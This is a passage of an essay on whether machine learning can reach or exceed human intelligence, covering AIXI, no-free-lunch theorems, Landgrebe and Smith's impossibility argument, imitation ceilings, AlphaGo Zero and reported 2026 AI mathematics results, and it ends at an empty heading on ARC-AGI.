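In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a learner called AIXI, which he argued was the most intelligent agent possible. It builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose that some computer program gives the probability of everything the learner will observe, but the learner doesn't know which program. It therefore considers all of them. Each program i gets a starting weight w_i, larger for shorter programs, and the learner gives any sequence of observations x the probability

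ξ(x) = Σ w_i μ_i(x)

where μ_i(x) is the probability that program i gives to x, and the weights add up to at most 1.

Suppose one program prints 010101… forever and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Another treats every digit as a coin toss and, being shorter, has a weight of 2⁻⁵. At first the coin-toss program counts for 32 times as much. But after twenty digits that fit the pattern, it has given them a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so its share of the sum is 2⁻²⁵, while the pattern program's share is still 2⁻¹⁰. The pattern program now counts for about 33,000 times as much. Solomonoff proved that whenever a computable process generates the data, the total expected squared error of such predictions stays finite, however long the sequence gets.

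AIXI uses this kind of mixture to choose actions. At each step, it works out which plan would bring the most reward up to some horizon, takes the plan's first action, observes the result and plans again. According to Schmidhuber, Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent who knew the true environment from the start, provided that a single policy can achieve this in every environment under consideration. If one door leads to lasting reward and the other to a trap, and nothing indicates which is which, no learner can find out safely. The set of all computable environments includes such traps, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole set.

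Hutter also showed that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, however foolish, passes this test if the set of environments includes all computable ones. They also showed that AIXI depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. With a bad choice of language, it can stick to a poor policy for as long as that policy keeps yielding a little reward.

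AIXI also assumes that somebody has supplied the reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer account, treats every task that requires intelligence as the maximisation of some expected utility. That's easy to accept for chess, but specifying the reward for nursing would be a large part of the problem.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of those. Hutter concedes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that his solution is "only formal". He also designed a computable version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. But *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives this version's computation time as on the order of t × 2^l,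 which is too long to be practical for programs of any useful length.

### Universal search and the hundred-bit program

The same exponential appears in universal search, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each program of l bits about 2^−l of the total time. If the best program has l bits and solves the problem in t steps, the search solves it in about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem gets, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

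That constant can be enormous. A 100-bit program takes up about as much space as twelve typed characters, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, candidates of that length. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 40,000 years to go through them all, and on average half that to find the right one. A real search would take longer, because the fastest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second and testing a program takes many operations. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 40 years, but adding ten bits to the program would bring the time back to about 40,000 years.

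Hutter found a way to avoid the large multiplier. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* spends part of its time searching for proofs that a candidate program gives the right answers within a stated time, and runs the candidate with the shortest proven time. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But finding the proof adds a fixed amount of time, which Schmidhuber warns may be huge. The problem also has to be "well-defined", meaning that it has a formal specification of the right answer, and few jobs have one.

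Learning can make search faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies universal search to current AI agents and gives a slowdown proportional to 1/m(A), where m(A) is the probability that the search assigns to the successful program A. If the search has no relevant knowledge, m(A) for a 100-bit program is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If training on earlier problems raised m(A) to one in a million, the search would need about a million trials, and the 40,000 years would shrink to a tiny fraction of a second. A language model that proposes changes to a program, as in AlphaEvolve, does something like this. But the formula doesn't establish whether training will raise m(A) for the programs that matter.

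Schmidhuber draws a more hopeful conclusion from this theory, arguing that a blueprint for universal AI already exists. Schmidhuber (2009) presents his own candidate, the Gödel machine, as optimal. It is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. In the earlier essay, he offers such results as evidence that software will keep up with hardware, and expects the history of computing to converge on a "singularity" around 2040. He also admits that nobody had built a Gödel machine. One likely difficulty is that engineers can rarely prove that a change will help, and usually adopt it because it did well in tests.

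AIXI is a known method whose definition fits on one line, but it is not a blueprint, because a builder would need an approximation that runs on a real computer and still works well. A forecaster who cites AIXI is therefore relying on somebody to invent that approximation, or on deep learning turning out to be one already.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known theorems about the limits of learning are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996 and extended to search with William Macready in 1997. They show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when tested on cases they haven't seen.

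Suppose each input consists of three binary digits, so there are eight possible inputs, and a hidden rule labels each one 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner sees the correct labels for seven inputs and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those seven labels, one giving the last input a 0 and the other a 1. If all 256 rules are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whether it comes from a coin flip, a sophisticated algorithm or an algorithm that deliberately picks the less natural pattern.

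So a learner can succeed only if it favours some rules over others, a preference called an inductive bias, and the world tends to follow the rules it favours. This bias could come from evolution or from training on earlier problems, so the theorems don't show that people must build in knowledge of each subject, though critics of machine learning sometimes draw that conclusion. The bias can also be very general. Solomonoff's method favours short programs and assumes nothing about chess or medicine, yet the theorems don't apply to it, because it doesn't treat all problems as equally likely.

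A learner that gets its bias from earlier data still needs some initial bias to learn from that data. In practice people choose this initial bias, but it can be much simpler than a million hand-written axioms. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training, when their weights are random. They also found that networks designed for images could learn regularities in unrelated kinds of data.

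Image recognition is one test of how far data can replace built-in assumptions, such as the one about an object's position that Brooks pointed to in convolutional networks. In 2020 Google researchers tried a transformer with much less built in about images. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but trained on 14 million to 300 million, it matched or beat them. Data did replace the assumptions, but it took roughly 10 to 230 times as many images. Using that many is expensive, and for some jobs nobody has that much data.

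In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could manage it. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples can in effect come from almost any distribution. Human behaviour doesn't follow an arbitrary distribution, and real learners have biases that may suit it. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that no practical learner has a suitable bias, which nobody has done.

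### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argues that no computer will ever reach human-level intelligence, however it is programmed. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), the argument is that building AGI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence, but that system is complex, and nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.

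"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems" such as clockwork, which have fixed boundaries and obey strict rules. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- Their elements, and the ways those elements interact, change over time.
- Different kinds of element play different roles, as proteins do in a cell.
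- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- Averages over the system's possible states don't predict its path.
- A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later (chaos).

Chaos alone makes long-range prediction very hard. If errors in a weather model doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Systems that change over time pose a separate problem for machine learning, because it trains on samples and works best when new cases resemble them. If a system keeps producing new behaviour, no sample of its past is adequate. Landgrebe and Smith think conversation and the brain are both systems of this kind.

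Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montréal, divides the case into two arguments. The first is that people cope with complex systems in their surroundings, and a machine could do so only with an adequate model of those systems. Simon responds by asking what counts as coping. People predict hurricanes poorly on their own, and the best tools they have are flawed computer models. If such models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too. If coping requires better models, then people can't cope either, and human-level intelligence doesn't require coping.

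The second argument is that the brain is too complex to emulate. Simon replies that this confuses copying a particular system with building another of the same type. Nobody can predict weeks ahead exactly where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but meteorologists can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. AGI requires only a system of the same type, meaning one with human-level intelligence, and such a system may not have to be as complex as a human. Copying a particular brain matters more to people who hope to upload their own minds.

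William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when an imperfect one would do. For instance, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, though human drivers are not. People act on partial models all the time, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act.

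Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a computer is a logic system, so whatever runs on it lacks the complexity that intelligence needs. Simon doubts this because simple rules in a computer can generate very complicated behaviour, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. He thinks neural networks also show several of the seven features, especially during training. People can train a network without predicting how it will behave, just as evolution produced brains without modelling them. The impossibility argument seems to me weakest here, because it treats building a system and predicting it as the same problem.

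Language models are also evidence against the book. Rapaport quotes its claim that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data a network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. ChatGPT came out the same year as the book, and Rapaport wrote in 2023 that it arguably did respond that way, though without understanding. The book also claims that mastering language is sufficient for AGI, so its defenders must either deny that current models have mastered language or give up the claim that such mastery is sufficient.

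### Does the argument exclude mathematics not yet discovered?

Landgrebe and Smith say that the impossibility holds for "a priori reasons of mathematics", which would rule out future methods as well as present ones. Rapaport distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" (no currently known mathematics can model complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no mathematics ever could). In his reading, Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker, epistemic one. They repeatedly refer to "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model, and even accept that mathematicians will discover new types.

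The book argues that those discoveries wouldn't be enough, because modelling complex systems would take an advance greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus. It adds that leading scientists have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport notes that the scientists are Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and that their pessimism isn't a proof. Hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

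A proof can cover methods that nobody has thought of. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behavior and then did the opposite, which is a contradiction. The proof applies even to programs not yet written, because Turing had defined exactly what counts as a program. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to his, but they have no such definition of all possible mathematics and derive no contradiction. Their claim about future mathematics is therefore a forecast that a breakthrough won't happen, and it needs evidence just as much as a forecast that one will.

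Rapaport and Simon were both responding to the first edition. The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the title and the claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. More examples of systems that existing mathematics handles badly can't establish that claim, because later mathematicians might discover better methods.

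## Whether a system that learns from people can surpass them

Learning from human work might have a limit even if learning in general does not. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, so it seems the best it can do is write what they would have written, including their mistakes. A model that learned from average doctors would then perform no better than an average doctor, however much computation it had. If this argument is right, forecasts that language models will keep improving past human level depend on some method other than imitation.

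### The ceiling as a theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that trains on an equal mix of their answers, with unlimited data, gets its lowest loss by reproducing their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

If each answer earns some reward, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. If three experts score 40, 50 and 60, the model would score 50. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model's expected reward can't exceed the best expert's.

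The theorem covers a model that gives answers in exactly the proportions it learned, makes one attempt at each question and trains only on the experts' answers. The leading systems of 2026 don't meet these conditions, and each departure gives them a way to exceed the theorem's limit.

### Averaging out errors

Engineers can make a model give its most probable answer more often by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable one.

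If a chess player always has 20 legal moves, plays the best one 62% of the time and plays each of the others 2% of the time, a model that copied those proportions would go wrong as often as the player, 38% of the time. At a temperature near 0, the model would play the best move every time, although the player it learned from did not. With many players, the effect resembles a majority vote, which corrects individual mistakes unless most players make the same one.

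Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers never gave the models the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. They then measured each model's strength over 300 games against the program Stockfish.

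At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95%, so the 1000 model's gain was large. Most of that gain came from a small share of positions, probably ones where a weak player is likely to blunder. But the 1500 model did no better than the best players in its data, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in the games. The experiment shows that imitation can outdo its source, but it doesn't show that averaging can produce very strong play, since 1500 is well below master level.

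### Combining what different people know

The same mechanism can pool knowledge. Suppose ten specialists each know every answer in their own field and guess at random among 20 possible answers in the other nine fields. Each specialist gets 14.5% of all questions right. When their answers to a question are combined, the correct answer has a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer has a probability of 4.5%, so a model that learns these probabilities and always gives the most probable answer gets every question right.

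This works only if the other nine guess at random. If they share a misconception, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% and repeats it. A model trained on real text may partly overcome this by learning from context which writers are reliable, but Zhang and colleagues leave that case to later work.

Pooling what many people have written can give a system knowledge that a specialist lacks, without enabling it to prove anything new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had proved nothing new, but it had found published papers that Bloom, a specialist in those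 problems, had missed.

### Making many attempts

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 500 attempts give a chance of over 99%. People can also make repeated attempts, but few could make 500 at a research problem.

OpenAI used search on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, a Japanese article on what AI will do to research, about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) worked for about 88 hours, or roughly a century of running time in total. Search on this scale still requires a way to recognise a correct attempt, and it helps little if the chance of producing one is so small that even a century isn't enough.

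### AlphaGo Zero and learning without examples

Training on a reward can raise p itself. The classic demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. The program learned the board game Go without seeing any human games.

Its network took in a board position and produced a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search produced a better set of move probabilities, π. Once the game was over and the result z was known, training lowered the loss

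(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second pulls its move choices towards those of the search. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better targets for the next round. At no point does a human player's level enter the calculation.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. In Go, then, imitating people limited the machine, and training it with a reward for winning removed that limit. But Go has rules that a computer can simulate perfectly and a winner that nobody disputes.

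### Does reinforcement learning add abilities to language models?

Language models are pretrained on human text, so reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities they already have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. On problems with checkable answers, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original "base" models solved more with many attempts.

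Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only A. Yue and colleagues found that the base models could already produce the successful lines of reasoning seen in the trained models. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

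Others soon disagreed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some that the base model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure because a base model given many attempts can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's reasoning capacity if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems, typically from easy to hard. This is plausible because a model never earns a reward for a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may help it solve the harder one.

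The dispute isn't settled, and part of it is about what counts as learning something new. A language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so in a sense every proof is already in the base model. By that standard AlphaGo Zero learned nothing either, because its random starting network could have played a perfect game by luck. A more useful test is whether the base model would find the answer in a practical number of attempts. If training raises the probability of a proof from 10⁻³⁰ to 1%, it has added an ability for all practical purposes. Yue and colleagues found evidence that the training methods of early 2025 mostly did not add abilities in this sense. They present reinforcement learning's unused potential as a reason to improve it.

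### The mathematics results of 2026

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

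The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* points out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that this became known only after an OpenAI model set a record on it. Neither point could explain most of the rise. But somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so the score shows a breadth that few if any mathematicians have, without showing that a model went beyond what people collectively knew.

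Open problems are a better test of whether a system can surpass people, because there is no human solution to copy. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

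Outside checking of these manuscripts is far from complete. About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. The company corrected or clarified fourteen others. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he adds that the company's claims of solving problems with a single agent on the first attempt remain unverified until other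 people can run the model.

The more famous results have had closer scrutiny, with mixed outcomes:

- **Navier–Stokes (8 September).** OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that the equations can break down. Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen later found that the Lean code and the paper don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.
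- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October).** OpenAI claimed to have disproved this conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker result than the paper's, but one strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.
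- **Yang–Mills theory (26 October).** OpenAI claimed a proof that this theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The second half of the problem, the "mass gap", is still open.
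- **The Riemann hypothesis (20 November).** This proof, by Levent Alpöge and Claude, has the strongest verification. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two of the programs that checked it come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, but nobody outside their team had checked it when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

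The verified results refute the simple form of the ceiling argument, since nobody had written these proofs for a model to imitate. How far the models went beyond human ideas is less clear. Mathematicians were already close to solving Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their work, which the company denied. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap, for which no such groundwork exists, is "pretty far off".

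The Riemann hypothesis might be different. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving it would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge's proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

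### Why automatic checks matter so much

During training, a proof checker supplies a reward that is nearly perfect and takes little compute. After training, it can filter out the failed proofs from a search, and outsiders can use it to verify a result without relying on the word of the company that produced it.

Even a slightly unreliable checker makes search much less useful. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard task and 1% of them are correct. A perfect checker accepts only those 100. A checker that also accepts 5% of the wrong attempts lets through 495 wrong attempts, so only about 17% of what it accepts is correct. Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards whatever gets past the checker, including mistakes that look convincing.

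Lean isn't a complete check even in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written at the top, and a person still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. In most professions, nobody can write down such a statement.

### Work that no program can check

Some evidence suggests that ability carries over from checkable work to other work. OpenAI described the model behind its gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as a general reasoning model with no special training for the contest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek says the same reinforcement learning system also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. A month before the result, Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade Olympiad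 proofs for training. However, the claims about the model and its training are OpenAI's own, and its methods are unreleased. Olympiad proofs are also still right or wrong by standards that experts share, even though no program marks them.

Mathematics provides some of the best evidence on the other side, because mathematicians have to explain their proofs as well as get them right, and no program can check an explanation. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to be correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his own work, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't yet teach much. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage, according to Infobae. On the same problems, the same model was much better at getting proofs right, which a computer could check, than at explaining them.

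That gap may partly reflect what OpenAI chose to train for, and it may close. The Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten thinks some of the October papers already cite other people's work better than earlier ones did. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because the questions were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but if they are right, the model can do part of a mathematician's job of choosing problems.

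So far, skill in mathematics seems to carry over to professional work, but only weakly. In the month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best score on GDPx, the benchmark of professional work, was 12%.

### The era of experience

In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a way to extend learning from reward to ordinary work. They accept much of the ceiling argument. They think imitation can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond people in important fields. They see a similar limit in rewards from human raters, because raters mark down good ideas they fail to appreciate. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years instead of short conversations.

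The reward would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The user would state a goal, and a trained network would turn it into a combination of these measurements, then adjust the combination if the user became dissatisfied. This answers part of the objection that most jobs have no score. But people would still have to notice when the measurements no longer reflect the goal, as when a tutor raises exam results by drilling pupils on past papers.

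Slow feedback is a harder problem. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, whereas a tutor might wait a year for an exam result and a doctor decades to learn whether a treatment prevented heart disease. Simulations could shorten the wait, but nobody can simulate a patient as exactly as a Go board. Silver and Sutton propose returning to older ideas from reinforcement learning, such as world models and ways of estimating long-term reward from early signs. These methods already exist, but anyone who relies on them in a forecast is still assuming that somebody will make them work for slow, messy tasks like tutoring and medicine. The results in Go and mathematics provide little evidence about whether that will happen.

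## The abilities learning is said to lack

Go and mathematics are narrow subjects, and critics of machine learning have long argued that it lacks abilities people use in nearly every job. In 2019 AI Impacts collected the published versions of this argument. The main entries were:

- **Innate knowledge.** Intelligence relies on prior knowledge that nobody can currently instil by training, evolve or write down.
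- **Data hunger.** Training a system to human level would take more data than people can generate or collect.
- **Causal models.** Machines don't build rich, flexible models of what causes what.
- **Compositionality.** They don't understand new combinations of familiar parts.
- **Abstract rules.** They pick up statistical patterns instead of rules, and have trouble with nested structures such as clauses within clauses.
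- **Transfer.** They can't apply the lessons of one task to another that differs from it.
- **Common sense.** They can't use everyday knowledge to understand language or a new situation.

AI Impacts took no position on how strong these arguments were. It noted that a reader could reject any of them by arguing either that human-level work doesn't need the ability or that current methods can produce it. It also listed long-standing tasks that researchers had failed to solve, such as answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. Language models now routinely answer open-ended questions, with some errors, but robot manipulation is still difficult.

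When machines overcome a shortfall, how they did it matters as much as how well they score. If the improvement came from more computation and data, it supports the claim that learning alone is enough, in the narrowest sense of "learning alone". If it needed a new training technique, it supports the claim only in a looser sense. If it came from software around the network, it may still support the current approach, but it doesn't show that a trained network can do the work by itself.

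### Combining familiar words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known test of compositionality in 2017. They created about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language, such as "walk twice" or "turn left and run", and trained recurrent networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. When they picked the test commands at random, the networks got over 99% right.

They then changed which commands the networks were trained on. The training commands included "jump" only by itself, but used the other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". Anyone who understood those would know what "jump twice" meant, but the best network got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. On commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best network got about 21% right.

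In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a fix in *Nature*. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 short exercises in which the meanings of the words kept changing. In each exercise, the network saw a few worked examples and then had to interpret new combinations. Memorising what "jump" meant was useless, so the network had to learn how to combine words. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%. On a similar puzzle with invented words, it did about as well as 25 human volunteers, who got about 81% right, and it made similar mistakes. But it failed every item in the test with longer sequences.

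The network had only about 1.4 million parameters, so the gain came from a new training technique rather than scale. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found another solution in 2022, using one of OpenAI's large pretrained models. Their prompt contained 14 examples showing how to split a command into simpler ones and solve those in order, and a short script expanded the model's compressed answers into full action sequences. With this method, the model got over 99% right, including on the long sequences, compared with 16% using ordinary step-by-step prompting. The improvement came from a procedure people had designed, though a model with less pretraining probably couldn't have followed it.

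### Common sense and causes

Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", followed by the question of what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough to answer the question. At the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, a pretrained language model with some extra training on similar sentences got 90%.

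Most of this gain came from scale, in the form of pretraining on a large body of text. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whose earlier paper on common sense is on the AI Impacts list, later co-wrote an article that declared the challenge defeated but argued that this didn't show that machines had common sense. The researchers behind the 90% result had doubts too, and suspected that models were exploiting accidental clues in the wording of such items. The results are therefore weak evidence that a model will use common sense reliably in unfamiliar situations.

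The causal argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes seeing from doing. When a barometer's needle is low, a storm is more likely, so P(storm | needle low) is high. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, so P(storm | do(needle low)), the probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down, is the ordinary chance of a storm. Pearl argues that a system that learns only from observations can't calculate the second probability unless it has a model of what causes what.

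One test gives a program two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asks which causes the other. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got 97% of these pairs right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods had to infer the cause from measurements, while GPT-4 worked from the names of the variables and had presumably read that altitude affects temperature. Learning causes from text does get around Pearl's objection, because text is full of reports on what happened when people intervened. But the test result shows only that a model can repeat known causes, and a system usually has to experiment to find an unknown one.

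### How much experience a machine needs

In 2016, Lake and several colleagues used the Atari game *Frostbite* to illustrate how much data machine learning needs. DeepMind's game-playing network had practised for about 924 hours, compared with about two hours for a human player, and still scored less than a tenth as much. In 2021, EfficientZero played a set of Atari games for two hours each, and its median score was 109% of the human score. It used a new machine learning technique, in which it learned a model of each game and used that model to plan its moves and get more out of each hour of play. It still scored far below the human score on *Frostbite*.

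Language models still need vast amounts of data. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, a roughly 10,000-fold difference. But the argument on AI Impacts' list was that people couldn't supply enough data, and for many tasks they have. Once pretrained, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Whether machines still learn more slowly than people therefore depends partly on whether pretraining counts as part of learning the new task or as the equivalent of human evolution and schooling.

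### Larson on abduction

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson added abduction to the list. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing inference into three kinds. Deduction draws out what must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction guesses at an explanation for a surprising fact. Someone who sees a wet street might guess that it has rained, but if the sky is clear and there's a fire engine nearby, they will guess something else.

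Larson argues that ordinary understanding depends on abduction, that abduction can't be reduced to deduction or induction, that machine learning is a form of induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. He concludes that general intelligence will require an idea nobody has had yet.

Programmers had automated abduction in restricted settings, such as diagnosing a fault from a list of possible ones, but a person had supplied the list. A 2019 test by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues also supplies the explanations. A program is given two observations and chooses which of two explanations fits them better. The best model scored 69% and people scored 91%. Larger pretrained models reached the high 80s within two years, mostly through scale. Larson can reply that the test leaves out the hard part, which is thinking of an explanation.

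The third and fourth steps of Larson's argument are less secure. Training generalises from examples, but the trained network may be able to do more than that. Evolution, which doesn't reason, produced animals that do. A network can also learn an ability that nobody knows how to program, as networks have done with grammar. A system that invented explanations for things it had never seen would count against Larson, and the ARC-AGI tests come closest to measuring that ability.

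### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

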